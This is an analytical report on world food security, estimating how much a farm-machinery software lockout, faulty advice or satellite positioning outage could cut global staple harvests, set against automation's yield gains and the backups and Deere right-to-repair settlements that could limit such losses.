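The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that changes in trade barriers, including both exporters' restrictions and importers' tariff cuts, caused about 45% of the rise in the world rice price in 2006–08 and almost 30% of the rise in the wheat price. By their estimate, a rice price that tripled would have only slightly more than doubled if governments had left their trade barriers unchanged. In 2010–11 the major rice exporters mostly kept selling, and the price of rice rose much less than the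 price of wheat.

Rising food prices can affect rich and poor countries very differently, as they did in the crisis of 1972–74. *The Coming Global Food Crisis?* (Degroot, 2026) reports that retail food prices rose by about a third in the United States and India between 1972 and 1974, while the price of rice in Bangladesh doubled in 1974 alone. Hundreds of thousands of people starved in the Sahel and Ethiopia. World prices were only part of the cause there. Local droughts had destroyed harvests, and high prices made it much harder to replace the lost food with imports.

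In 2022, prices rose even though the world later harvested a record wheat crop. Russia and Ukraine together supplied 12% of all traded calories, according to *From bad to worse* (Glauber, Laborde Debucquet and Mamun, 2023). Drought had reduced harvests in 2021, and supply chains were still recovering from the pandemic. Monthly wheat prices rose above their peaks in this century's two earlier crises, but began to fall in June as the Northern Hemisphere harvest came in.

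*International cooperation was key to stabilize wheat prices* (Kuhla, Puma and Otto, 2024) uses a price model to estimate how much worse the crisis could have been. The model put the average wheat price from July 2022 to June 2023 at 37% above its average for 2000–2020, close to what buyers actually paid. Two agreements let Ukraine resume exports, one through its Black Sea ports and the other through the European Union by road, rail and river. If both had failed, the price would have been 8 percentage points higher. If several other countries had also kept the restrictions they introduced at the start of the crisis, it would have been 13 points higher.

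Some countries would have faced severe shortages despite these modest changes in the average price. A complete blockade of Ukraine's exports would have reduced Tunisia's usual wheat supply by 44%, compared with 13% in the scenario based on real events. Tunisia would have had to draw on reserves, find other sellers or eat less wheat.

Kuhla and colleagues also simulated a worst case, in which Ukraine exported nothing, the harvest failures of 2007 recurred and countries restricted exports as they did then. The wheat price rose to 90% above its long-term average. The model excludes high energy prices and shortages of other crops, so the real price could have risen further. It also excludes emergency measures that could have lowered the price, such as feeding less wheat to animals. The researchers estimate that feeding animals 30% less wheat worldwide would reduce demand for wheat by about 4.5%,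 even after people replaced the lost meat with other food.

### Why 2026 has not become a global harvest failure

Several of the conditions behind earlier crises returned in 2026. War disrupted grain exports from the Black Sea, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made fuel and fertilizer more expensive, and El Niño brought bad weather to some growing regions. Even so, FAO forecast on 4 December that the world would harvest 3,000 million tonnes of cereals, only 1.7% less than the very large 2025 crop. It expected people, livestock and industry to use 2,974 million tonnes in 2026/27, slightly less than the harvest.

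FAO's index of food prices averaged 132 points in November, 5.4% higher than a year earlier but about 18% below its peak in March 2022. The index covers meat, dairy products, vegetable oils and sugar as well as cereals, so it can rise when grain is plentiful. Cereal prices fell by 2.8% in November, as a large American harvest made maize cheaper.

The war interrupted shipping more than it reduced the world's crop. FAO expected trade in cereals to shrink by 3.3% in 2026/27, almost entirely because of wheat, while world cereal stocks grew by 1.8%. Much of the increase was wheat that Russia and Ukraine had grown but could not easily export. World stock figures include this grain, so they overstate the supply available to importers in regions such as North Africa.

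El Niño also harmed some regions and helped others, as it has in the past. In December, South African farmers looked likely to plant about 10% less maize because of the risk of drought and high costs, while Argentina's maize crop had strong prospects. A shared machinery fault would help unaffected farmers only by raising the prices they received.

Expensive fertilizer reduces harvests more slowly than drought does. A third of the world's seaborne fertilizer trade, or about 1.33 million tonnes a month, normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, according to ZEF, a development research centre in Bonn. FAO found that fertilizer was least affordable between April and June, when many northern farmers had already planted and some had bought the fertilizer they needed. High costs are now discouraging farmers from planting more wheat for the 2027 harvest. Degroot warned in September that 2027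 could bring the worst food crisis in more than fifty years, but this is one writer's judgement, and FAO's outlook for wheat and maize is much less alarming.

The rice supply is less secure. FAO expected the harvest to fall for the first time in four seasons, because El Niño had brought bad weather and growers were earning less from the crop. That would leave production below consumption. Some Asian countries were also buying more, and the international price rose by 4.8% in November.

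China and India hold most of the world's rice reserves, which could still be the second highest on record, and their governments keep the grain mainly for their own people. Only about a tenth of the world's milled rice is traded internationally, so a small change in what a few countries buy or sell can move the price sharply. A technical fault would probably spare most of the rice crop, but a wheat shortage could still raise the price of rice, as it did in 2008.

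A technical fault that cut the world's cereal harvest by 2% in 2026 would have removed another 60 million tonnes, turning the expected surplus of 26 million tonnes into a deficit of 34 million, about 1% of a year's use. World stocks could easily have covered the deficit if their owners had been willing to sell. Because so much wheat was already stuck around the Black Sea, importers would have had to rely heavily on the automated farms of North America, Europe and Australia, where the fault might have occurred.

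### How a technical failure would spread differently

A shared fault would do most of its damage in exporting countries, because their farms are the most automated. In the earlier example, an attack on one large machinery vendor reduced the world's maize harvest by 0.9%. If exporters had no spare stocks and kept domestic consumption unchanged, maize exports would fall by about 7.5%. A month without satellite positioning during planting could reduce the world's maize harvest by 3–4% and, on the same assumptions, exports by 25–33%.

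These assumptions are deliberately harsh. In the United States, ethanol plants use about a third of the maize crop and livestock eat much of the rest. As the price rose, ethanol producers and livestock farmers would buy less, which would free some grain for export. In Verschuur and colleagues' results for maize, consumption fell by about 1% for each 10% rise in price. At that rate, losing 0.9% of the crop would raise the price by about 9%, and losing 3–4% would raise it by 30–40%, if no one drew on stocks. If governments shielded half of the world's consumers from the increase, the price would rise twice as much.

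Martin and colleagues compared the effects of a 25% fall in yields in two parts of the world. A failure in South Asia and in eastern and southern Africa would leave about 160 million more people undernourished, because farmers there would lose income just as food became more expensive. A failure in Europe and North America would raise world prices much more but increase global hunger less. Farmers in many developing countries would benefit from the higher prices and grow more.

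Technical faults would be more like the northern failure, so hunger might rise less than one would expect from the jump in prices. But in the simulation, poverty and hunger still increased in eastern and southern Africa, where farmers could not grow much more. People in cities, who buy all their food, would also gain nothing from higher maize prices.

The relief also depends on farmers elsewhere being able to plant more. After a drought in the American Midwest, farmers in Brazil and Argentina can do this a few months later. If a faulty update or an attack had disabled farm machines in all three countries, many of the farmers best placed to make up the loss would be waiting for the same repair. Smallholders could still plant more by hand, but they supply little of the grain traded internationally.

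*Sudden failures* would give buyers less warning than a drought, which develops over weeks and raises prices gradually as the crop deteriorates. An attack could stop planting overnight, but the harvest would still be months away, so importers would have time to order grain from elsewhere before any shortage began. A failure that stopped combines or grain terminals at harvest would be harder to manage, especially in countries that had run down their stocks while waiting for the new crop.

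*Verifying* the loss would be difficult in a different way. Traders can follow a drought through rainfall records and satellite images of the crop. After a planting stoppage, weekly government reports would soon show how much land farmers had left unplanted, but the loss would depend on how quickly they caught up and on the summer weather. Estimates of the maize lost to the solar storm of May 2024 differed by a factor of 24, even though researchers made them long after the event.

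A government deciding whether to restrict exports would have to act on much rougher figures. If its advisers thought the loss could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, it might prepare for 5% to avoid blame for a shortage at home. The machine makers would have the best information, because their systems record how many machines are working and how much land they have covered. Publishing those figures quickly could calm the market, but a company facing lawsuits would have a reason to keep them private.

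Subtle faults, such as software applying too little fertilizer, would be the hardest to verify. If one were discovered only at harvest, the shortage would appear just when buyers expected new supplies.

Importers would also want larger stocks in case the failure happened again. A drought this year is a poor predictor of rainfall next year, but an unrepaired flaw or an attacker still at large could stop the next planting too. If all importers tried to add two weeks' worth of imports to their stocks, demand for traded grain would rise by about 4%. For maize, this would tighten the market as much as losing another 0.5% of the world crop.

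Each importer would have good reason to buy extra food as a reserve in case the failure recurred. But these purchases would raise prices when food was already scarce, and the poorest countries would be least able to compete. A trusted announcement that engineers had found and repaired the cause could therefore reduce this buying and lower prices even before farmers resumed work.

### Crop forecasts and trading programs

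Forecasts help ration a poor harvest, because traders who expect a shortage bid up the price early, which spreads the cut in consumption over more months. Suppose a crop that has to last twelve months is 5% too small and nobody has stocks. If traders know this from the start, consumption must fall by 5% throughout the year. If they discover it after six months, consumption must fall by 10% for the remaining six. Under the earlier rule that a 1% cut in consumption requires a 5% rise in price, the late discovery raises the price by 50% instead of 25%.

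Many forecasters already use the same satellite images, weather models and government reports. Anyone who relied on USDA's forecast of a record maize crop during the 1970 blight would have shared its error. AI forecasts could also share an error if they were trained on past seasons in which late planting always came with wet weather. They might misjudge a dry spring in which farmers planted late because their machines had stopped.

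Some forecasts may also come to depend on records from the machines. An outage at a large vendor could then both stop planting and cut off the data on how much land remained unplanted. Forecasters could still use satellite images and farm surveys, but these would take longer to show the effect.

Trading programs could amplify an error by all buying or selling on the same signal. If they overestimated the loss, the price might rise enough for a government to restrict exports, and the restriction could last long after the programs had corrected their estimates. Traders with their own information have a strong incentive to bet against such errors. A company whose inspectors found the crop in good condition, for example, could profit by selling while others were buying. Such trades should shorten a false alarm, though a few days may be enough to cause panic.

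Little public evidence shows how similar grain traders' programs are. Paulus, Obersteiner and Ranger warn in *Getting into the doughnut* (2025) that similar strategies among large companies may smooth out small disturbances but make the food system more vulnerable to large ones. They give the example of Covantis, a digital platform set up by the world's largest grain traders. Covantis mainly handles shipping documents, so sharing it does not make its users forecast or trade alike. But if it failed during a shortage, it could delay cargoes from several companies at once, including grain from countries with normal harvests.

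## How the added losses compare with those automation prevents

Even a small loss of grain can raise prices sharply, so it matters whether a shared fault would remove 0.5% of the world's harvest or 5%. A two-week failure at one large machinery vendor would probably remove less than 1%. Automation probably adds more food over time than such a failure would remove, but most of its measured benefits are lower costs and slightly better average harvests. There is much less evidence that it helps in years when many regions have poor harvests.

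### The most that one vendor could take from the harvest

Deere's engaged acres give a rough upper limit on the damage one vendor's failure could do. Deere counts more than 520 million, about 13% of the world's cropland, which FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) puts at about 1,600 million hectares. If this land gave average yields, all of it would have to lose about 38% of its crops for the world to lose 5%.

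The result changes little if farmland is measured by harvested area, which counts a field twice if it grows two crops in a year. Milling MEA's *Global harvested crop area hits 23-year high as cereals, organic farming expand* gives a harvested area of 1,490 million hectares in 2023. The engaged acres are 14% of that total, and each would have to lose about 35%.

Yields make more difference. American farmers harvested about 11 tonnes of maize per hectare in 2024, nearly twice the world average, though their wheat yields are close to average. The table therefore also shows the loss required under two assumed yields for the land, one and a half times the average and twice the average.

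| Land counted | Share of world cropland | Loss needed at average yields | At 1.5 times the average | At twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All engaged acres | 13% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Highly engaged acres | 4.8% | Over 100% | 69% | 52% |

The lower row matters because highly engaged land is more likely to depend on the platform. At average yields, destroying the entire crop on the 190 million highly engaged acres would reduce the world harvest by just under 5%.

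The engaged acres also lie in both hemispheres, so they are not all planted in the same two weeks. A short outage could not cause losses close to these on every acre.

### Four cases

The cases below use the loss calculation, which multiplies a region's share of world output by the exposed share, the fraction of work caught in its critical window, and the yield loss. Output here means calories from maize, wheat, rice and soybeans.

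The main case is a lockout that stops all of one large vendor's machines from 29 April to 12 May. Spring-planted crops in North America and Europe supply about 20% of the world's staple calories. The vendor's machines are assumed to plant 40% of that share.

On 28 April 2024, American farmers still had 73% of their maize to plant. Soybeans were further behind, with about 35% planted after the solar storm two weeks later, according to Farm Progress. Some farmers would borrow a machine or catch up later, so the case assumes that half of the vendor's share is two weeks late.

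Griffin and colleagues' figures for the share of potential yield maize reaches by planting week imply that a two-week delay reduces yield by about 4% on land due for planting in the first week of May, 14% in the second and 21% in the third. Illinois planting trials suggest a loss nearer 5%, but they leave out the effect of having less time for harvest. Soybeans usually tolerate delay better than maize. The case assumes a 10% loss.

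In the wrong-advice case, the two breadbaskets are the United States and Brazil, which together grow about a quarter of the world's staple calories. American dealers report that data-analysis services are used on 31% of acres. The case assumes the same share in Brazil and, more pessimistically, that every service makes the same mistake. No trial has measured how much yield such a mistake would cut, so the 10% in the table is a guess. Southern corn leaf blight cut yields in vulnerable fields by about 18% in 1970, and using that figure instead would nearly double the result.

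The last column shows the same lockout after one vendor's share has risen to 60%. Farmers have fewer unaffected machines to borrow, so more of the work is late and the delays are longer.

| Input | Two-week lockout | Season of wrong advice | Lockout with 60% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world staple calories | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Exposed share | 40% (assumed) | 31% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) |
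| Fraction of work affected | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
| Yield loss | 10% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 15% (assumed) |
| World loss | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

A lockout would remove less of world output in a drought year like 1988, because the drought would already have destroyed part of the crop that the lockout threatens. Jehn and colleagues found that American production fell by 29% that year. If three-quarters of the threatened crop is American, the lockout would remove about 0.3% of world output instead of 0.4%.

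The interaction could also increase losses. Maize planted late might flower in the hottest weeks, and if that doubled the damage, the lockout would cause a 0.6% loss. But a dry spring leaves more days fit for planting, which would help farmers catch up.

| Case | World loss | Compared with the 1988 record |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week lockout | 0.4% | 7% |
| Season of wrong advice | 0.4% | 7% |
| Lockout, 60% exposed, same harm per farm | 0.6% | 11% |
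| Lockout, 60% exposed, fewer spare machines | 1.3% | 23% |
| Lockout, 90% exposed, fewer spare machines | 1.9% | 34% |
| Record shock of 1988 | 5.5% | 100% |
| Two-week lockout in a year like 1988 | 5.8% | 105% |

These percentages slightly overstate the losses from faults, because the 1988 figure covers all the main crops and the cases cover only four. The errors in the assumed inputs are much larger. The main case would fall to 0.2% if the yield loss were 5% instead of 10%, and rise to 0.8% if it were 20%.

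Drought causes most of the loss in the combined case, and a drought and a lockout are unlikely to coincide by accident. World output falls more than 3% below trend in about one year in ten. If a lockout had a 1% chance each year, it would coincide with such a shortfall about once in a thousand years. An attacker would also struggle to time a lockout at planting to coincide with a drought, because nobody in early May knows whether the American summer will be dry. The attacker could wait for a drought and strike at harvest, but farmers can usually delay harvest longer than planting.

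The length of the lockout could change these results far more than the share of the crop exposed to it. Suppose the lockout lasted until the end of June, and nobody found another way to plant the 73% of the crop still unsown. With only 40% of the crop exposed, the world would lose 5.8% of its staple calories (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.73), slightly more than it lost in 1988. If half of the affected farmers found another machine or got their own working, the loss would fall to 2.9%.

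An outage would probably end before two months, because the vendor would want its customers' machines running again and many farmers would pay heavily to get around the lock. But repairing every connected Deere machine by hand after a bad update could take 40 days, so the loss could fall between the estimates for two-week and two-month outages.

### A world without electricity or industry

A collapse of the industries that supply farms would do far more damage. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated what would happen to yields if a worldwide catastrophe destroyed electricity supplies. The causes they considered include nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a severe solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks on power grids and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work.

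The researchers divided the world's farmland into a fine grid and fitted a statistical model to 80% of the cells, keeping the rest to test it. The model relates each crop's yield to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then lowered the inputs to the levels that might remain after the catastrophe.

In the first year, farmers use up stored supplies. Electric irrigation pumps stop, nitrogen fertiliser falls to about 12% of normal, pesticides fall about as far, and people slaughter most livestock, which leaves little manure. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticide, and they work with draught animals.

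| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The loss, weighted by each crop's share of staple calories, is about 31% in the first year, roughly six times the 1988 record, and about 45% afterwards, roughly eight times the record. North America and Oceania lose the most, about 48% once stocks run out, and parts of central Europe could lose 75%. Africa loses less, about 26%, because its farmers use fewer manufactured inputs.

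A farm software failure would leave almost all of these inputs in place. Tractors run on stored diesel throughout the model's first year, so that year's losses of 15–37% come from missing fertiliser, pesticides, manure and water, none of which disappears when a tractor's computer fails. Power stations and fertiliser factories would also keep working, as would the engineers trying to repair the software.

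The model also estimates that soybean yields would be 36% lower without any machinery. This is a poor guide to the losses from a software fault, because it compares fields farmed with machines to fields farmed by hand or with animals, and a tractor can still work a field without its guidance system. The two kinds of field also differ in seed, roads and access to credit, which the model does not include.

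Moersdorf and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger than their estimates because they had no worldwide data on seed supply or crop varieties. Some results are doubtful. For example, the model predicts higher rice yields without pesticides, which probably reflects flaws in the data.

A solar storm could cause both kinds of failure, since it can disrupt satellite positioning and damage the large transformers that power grids depend on. A replacement transformer takes 12 to 24 months to make. The North American grid held up reasonably well during the May 2024 storm, and Griffin and colleagues connect this with almost 35 years of planning for such storms. If a storm did break the grid, most of the harm to harvests would come from lost electricity, which would also hurt farms that don't use satellite guidance.

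### Gains in an ordinary year

The evidence that automation saves farmers money is clearer than the evidence that it increases harvests. In 2016 the USDA economist David Schimmelpfennig estimated that guidance raised operating profits on American maize farms by about 2.5% and variable-rate equipment by about 1%. A farmer who stops spraying the same strip twice earns more but may not harvest more grain, and only extra grain can offset the losses in the four cases.

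*Faster planting* increases the harvest. Griffin and colleagues' formula, which calculates a planter's capacity from its width, speed and efficiency, gives 15.9 acres an hour for a 12-row planter and 31.8 for a 24-row planter. On a farm with 1,600 acres of maize and ten-hour working days, the wider planter finishes in five days instead of ten, so the average acre is planted two and a half days earlier. In early May, when each day's delay reduces the yield by about 0.3%, this raises the farm's yield by about 0.75%.

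Guidance helped make such wide planters practical, but many farmers buy one to farm more land. If the farm doubles in size, planting still takes ten days and yields don't improve.

Accurate steering raises yields most in crops that grow underground. Peanut farmers must dig along the same lines they planted, and steering by hand reduces the yield by 11%. Griffin, Thompson and Porter explain that farmers need centimetre accuracy at planting to find those lines months later. Wheat and rice gain much less, because the plants next to a gap grow extra stems and partly fill it.

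*Targeted spraying* mainly saves herbicide, and the main figures come from Deere, which sells the sprayers. In August 2026 Deere put the saving at more than 50%, while its 2025 report said "up to 50%". The 2025 report also says that the ExactShot planter system can cut starter fertiliser by as much as 60%. Deere promises "meaningful yield improvement" from its combined technologies but gives no figure.

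The Association of Equipment Manufacturers, an American trade group, estimated in 2021 that precision technology had raised crop production by about 4%. Its members sell the equipment, so the estimate is probably optimistic.

*Pest detection* could raise yields more than the other uses because pest and disease losses are so large. In 2019 the plant scientist Serge Savary and colleagues estimated that pests and diseases take a little over 20% of the world's wheat, maize and soybeans. If we assume that earlier detection would save a twentieth of that, harvests would rise by about 1.3%. Earlier detection helps only if the farmer has an effective treatment and can apply it in time.

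*Irrigation control* applies water when the crop needs it. In Moersdorf and colleagues' model, maize yields are 40% lower without irrigation, but that figure measures the effect of the water, not of the software that schedules it. A farmer who already irrigates adequately will mostly save water and electricity from the software. Most maize in the American Midwest depends on rain, so better irrigation control would not help it.

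*Digital advice* has the best independent evidence, mostly from small farms. In 2019 the economists Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined trials of farm advice sent by mobile phone in India and sub-Saharan Africa, and found an average yield gain of about 4%. Those services were much simpler than today's AI advisers. The farmers who used them had more to gain than a farmer in Iowa, who can already ask a dealer or an agronomist.

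### Help in a bad year

A technology that adds 2% to every harvest makes the world better fed, but it doesn't make harvests far below the trend any rarer. Consumption, livestock numbers and trade gradually adjust to the larger crop, so a failure still takes away grain that people have come to expect.

Faster planting is the clearest exception because it helps most in a wet spring. If planting runs into late May, each day of delay reduces yield by about 1%, and the farm with the wider planter gains about 2.5% instead of 0.75%. Faster planters could have prevented part of the 4% loss from late planting in Illinois in 2019, but they cannot work on waterlogged ground, and planting date explains only 13% of the yearly variation in the state's yields.

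Targeted spraying may help least when weeds are most widespread. If they cover the whole field, the cameras open nearly every nozzle, and the farmer needs almost the full amount of herbicide.

Jehn and colleagues' results suggest that pest detection would also do little to reduce losses in the worst years. Pests and diseases destroy a large part of the crop almost every year, but the researchers traced only one country's worst harvest to them, Madagascar's in 2013, when locusts swarmed. Detection would help much more if a new disease threatened several breadbaskets, as the blight of 1970 might have done if more countries had grown the vulnerable maize.

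Drought is the main cause of bad harvests, and automation offers only limited help against it. Irrigation protects a crop as long as the water lasts, and careful scheduling can make it last longer. On rain-fed land, higher yields may even bring greater risk. David Lobell and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that Midwestern maize had become more sensitive to drought as farmers planted it more densely, and precision planters make dense, even planting easier.

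Automation could help more when many workers are absent at once. Suppose an epidemic kept a fifth of drivers at home in the regions whose spring-planted crops supply 20% of the world's staple calories. If half of the crops those drivers would have planted went in two weeks late and yielded 10% less, the world would lose 0.2% of its staple calories (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1), half as much as in the two-week lockout. Machines that needed fewer drivers would prevent some of that loss.

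Forecasts can protect farmers in a bad season without protecting the harvest. In an experiment across 250 villages in Telangana, India, the economists Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues gave some villages a long-range forecast of when the monsoon would begin. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they expected planted about a fifth less land than similar farmers without the forecast. Those who learned that it would come earlier spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs.

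Planting less after a forecast of a poor season helped families in the villages avoid spending money on a crop likely to do badly. But if millions of farmers did the same, India would plant less in a poor year, and the national harvest could be smaller than without the forecast. The villages received their forecasts in 2022, and no comparable trial has yet measured how the government's AI messages of 2025 affected yields.

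### What would reverse the balance

For a single farm, the losses seen so far are small compared with any plausible benefit. MPR News (2026) reports that the solar storm of May 2024 cost affected farms an average of $17,000, which is probably too high because it is close to the harshest case in Griffin and colleagues' calculations. Even at that figure, if an extreme storm hit during the busiest planting weeks about once in 36 years, a farm would lose only about $470 a year on average. On 1,600 acres, guidance would cover that loss by saving about 30 cents an acre a year.

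The same comparison works for total output. Automation and its failures have equal effects on average when

yearly chance of failure = average yield gain ÷ (fraction of work affected × yield loss)

The exposed share does not appear in this formula because it increases the gain and the loss by the same factor. Doubling the number of automated farms doubles both, unless it also leaves farmers with fewer spare machines.

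| Average yield gain from automation | Failures that would cancel it, two-week lockout | Failures that would cancel it, 60% exposed and fewer spare machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | One every 25 years | One every 52 years |
| 1% | One every 5 years | One every 10 years |
| 2% | One every 2.5 years | One every 5 years |

No vendor is known to have had a lockout on this scale, so automation very probably increases the average harvest if it raises yields by even 1%. This conclusion is weaker if nearly all of automation's benefit is lower costs rather than higher yields.

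O'Connor and colleagues, cited by Griffin and colleagues, estimated that precision agriculture had brought American farming more than $5.8 billion in benefits up to 2017, but that losing satellite positioning during planting could cost $15 billion across six crops. Spread evenly over twenty years, the benefits come to about $290 million a year, so one such failure about every 50 years would cancel them. The yearly benefit was probably well above that average by 2017, because many more farms had adopted the technology by then.

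The loss can exceed all the past gains from guidance because farms that have reorganised around it do not return to their old efficiency when they lose it. In 2010 Griffin assumed that they would, and estimated that a whole season without satellite guidance would cost Midwestern farms only $500 million.

Average output also doesn't show whether automation makes a very large world shortfall more or less likely, which is what someone worried about famine needs to know. If world output follows a bell curve around its trend with a standard deviation of 2.3%, it falls more than 5% below trend in about 1.5% of years, which fits the single case since 1961. A two-week lockout with a 1% yearly chance would barely change this, adding one shortfall of that size about every 13,000 years, or every 2,600 years with 60% exposed and fewer spare machines.

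A failure that lasted the whole planting season could cause such a shortfall even in normal weather. Automation would then lower the overall risk only if it steadied ordinary harvests enough to outweigh this added risk. The table shows how rare the season-long failure would have to be.

| Reduction in the world harvest's yearly variation | Season-long failures must be rarer than |
|---|---|
| None | Any failure raises the risk |
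| 0.3% | One in 4,000 years |
| 2% | One in 600 years |
| 10% | One in 140 years |

The smaller reductions seem more likely on present evidence. If faster planting removed a quarter of the variation that comes from planting dates, yields on the farms using it would vary about 1.6% less. Those farms grow only part of the world's crop, so the reduction for the world harvest might be nearer 0.3%. Better irrigation in dry years or earlier control of a new crop disease could increase that reduction, and denser planting could offset some of it.

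Whether automation adds more losses than it prevents in the worst years therefore depends mainly on how likely a season-long failure is and how many farmers could plant without the failed system. At the two-month loss of 5.8%, the world loss would fall to 5% if only about one in seven affected farmers had another way to plant. If half did, the failure and the weather together would cause a 5% loss only when the weather had already taken more than 2% of the crop. Yield records from automated and conventional farms in the same districts, covering several droughts and wet springs, would show how much automation steadies harvests.

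## Backups for machines, signals and software

A season-long failure would do much less harm if most of the affected farmers could still plant, so the most valuable backups are those that keep working when the shared system stops. Some common backups would stop too. A spare receiver with the same faulty software would fail along with the original, and a second brand of tractor would not help if both brands get their positioning corrections from the satellite that failed.

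### Backup signals

The failure of an Inmarsat satellite over Australia in 2023 and the solar storm over the Midwest in 2024 called for different backups. Some farms have their own base station, a fixed receiver that measures the error in the satellite signals and radios the correction to the tractor. These farms did not need the Inmarsat satellite. But in the solar storm, single base stations seem to have been among the least reliable sources of corrections.

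| Backup | If one satellite system fails | If a correction satellite fails | In a severe solar storm | Can it guide a planter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver that uses several satellite systems | Works | No help | Helps somewhat | Only with corrections |
| Second correction satellite | No help | Works | Unreliable | Yes |
| Farm's own base station | No help | Works | Unreliable | Yes |
| Corrections by mobile internet | No help | Works where there is coverage | Better than a single station | Yes |
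| Long-range ground radio | Works | Works | Mostly works | No |
| Row markers | Work | Work | Work | Yes |

*Using several satellite systems* protects a receiver against a fault in one of them. Russia's GLONASS broadcast wrong data for about 11 hours in April 2014, and a fault on the ground stopped Europe's Galileo for nearly a week in July 2019. Receivers that also used GPS could keep working. Many new farm receivers can already use several systems, so this protection adds little to their price. But all four global systems send their signals through the same ionosphere on similar frequencies, so a solar storm or a jammer can disrupt them together.

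A *base station* typically costs $10,000–20,000. Spread over ten years, a $15,000 station would cost a 2,000-hectare farm about 75 cents a hectare each year, and neighbours within radio range could share the cost.

*Ground-based positioning* needs no satellites. The best-known system, eLoran, uses tall masts to send powerful low-frequency signals over hundreds of kilometres. In 2025 the British government set aside £71 million for a national eLoran network. The system is accurate to roughly 10 to 20 metres, which is enough to keep a ship on course but not to plant rows less than a metre apart. The Australian company Locata makes ground transmitters that give positions accurate to centimetres, and some mines have used them, but a farming district would need transmitters within sight of every field.

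### SouthPAN and automatic switching

SouthPAN, the public correction service for Australia and New Zealand, shows what a more robust signal costs. It improves accuracy to as little as 10 centimetres without mobile coverage, but it relied on a single satellite, and the Inmarsat failure of April 2023 took it off the air. The following month the two governments announced a 20-year contract with Inmarsat for a service on a new satellite, due to begin in 2027. The contract is worth A$187.4 million, according to Geoscience Australia's *Australia & New Zealand sign major contract with Inmarsat* (2023). The governments were also seeking a second satellite service so that SouthPAN could keep broadcasting if one failed.

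The contract costs about A$9.4 million a year. That is less than 40 cents for each of Australia's roughly 25 million hectares of crops, even if shipping, aviation and construction carried none of the cost. A second service at the same price would double the figure. It would protect users if one satellite failed, but not if the corrections were wrong, because both satellites would broadcast the same errors.

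A second signal also helps little if the receiver doesn't switch to it. Jennifer Brindle, a surveyor quoted in Space & Defense's *SouthPAN Outage Highlights Need for Redundancy Services* (2023), was charting the sea floor south of Kangaroo Island when the satellite failed. Her company used a commercial correction service with other satellites, so it could switch and continue, but she called for a seamless changeover. Farmers could also get corrections by mobile internet, though Middleton notes that patchy coverage in rural Australia would leave many without them.

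In Australia, a receiver that switches automatically between correction services without converting the coordinates could steer a planter across rows it had already sown. The continent drifts north-east by about 7 centimetres a year, and services may define their coordinates by its position in different years. Two services can therefore place the same furrow more than a metre apart.

### Machines that can work alone

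Row markers are arms that scratch a line in the soil where the centre of the tractor will pass next. They need no signal, and a set costs a few thousand dollars on a medium-sized planter. Very wide planters usually lack them because each arm would have to reach half the planter's width beyond its end, which is 60 feet on a 120-foot planter.

A farm with a very wide planter could keep its old one as a backup. If the old one has half as many rows, planting takes twice as long, which often still fits within the critical window. The farm would also need a compatible tractor that the outage hasn't stopped.

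Manual driving is easier to preserve. Steering by eye is about 10% slower, so on a farm that plants 200 hectares a day, a day of practice each spring would leave about 20 hectares to plant later. The farmer would also learn in advance which machines have no manual setting.

Vendors can make *offline operation* possible by storing maps, field boundaries and licences on the machine. The licences matter because a machine may need to check with a server that its owner has paid for a function. If it can go only three days without a check, a week-long server failure could switch off working equipment. Allowing 60 days would cover most planting seasons, and the only disadvantage for the vendor would be some delay in cutting off customers who don't pay. A farmer can test a machine by disconnecting it for two weeks in winter and then trying all its spring jobs.

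*Local spare parts* help with ordinary breakdowns and with the shortages that develop slowly after a vendor leaves a country. They help with a software fault only if some of the spare displays and controllers still have an older version of the software.

### Deere's repair settlements

Farmers could repair their own machines much faster if they had the dealers' software. In April 2026, Deere agreed to settle a class action over its control of repairs. It will pay $99 million to farms that have paid its dealers to repair large equipment since January 2018. For ten years it must also offer farmers the digital tools to maintain, diagnose and repair tractors, combines and sugarcane harvesters, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026).

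Two other terms of John Deere's proposed right-to-repair settlement matter more in an outage. Deere must make offline diagnosis available by the end of 2026, along with the database of known problems that its dealers use, according to the University of Maryland's *Proposed Settlement Announced in Right-to-Repair Litigation Against John Deere*. It must also release future diagnostic software to farmers and independent mechanics once half of its dealers have it.

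A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in May. It was still awaiting final approval in early December, when a Missouri farmer asked the court to suspend the settlement's deadlines because of missing and duplicated repair records (Martin, *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*, 2026).

In July Deere reached a separate ten-year settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states. It lets owners clear fault codes, reprogram electronic parts and restart machines after an emissions shutdown, according to Plant Services' *FTC and States Secure Right to Repair Settlement with Deere & Company*. Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that dealers may not retaliate against owners who do their own repairs. Deere agreed to comply even before the court approved the order. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John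 Deere Right to Repair Agreement* describes this settlement as the better deal for farmers, partly because it ties the price of tools to what dealers pay.

Both settlements could help a great deal after a faulty update, provided that farmers have the tools before it arrives and can load a working version without Deere's servers. They would not restore a lost satellite signal. By the earlier estimate, 5,000 technicians would need 40 days to repair all of Deere's connected machines. The table shows how much faster the work would go if owners and independent mechanics helped, each repairing two machines a day.

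| Owners and mechanics making repairs | Machines repaired per day | Time to repair all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 40 days |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 37.5 days |
| 100,000 | 230,000 | About 5 days |

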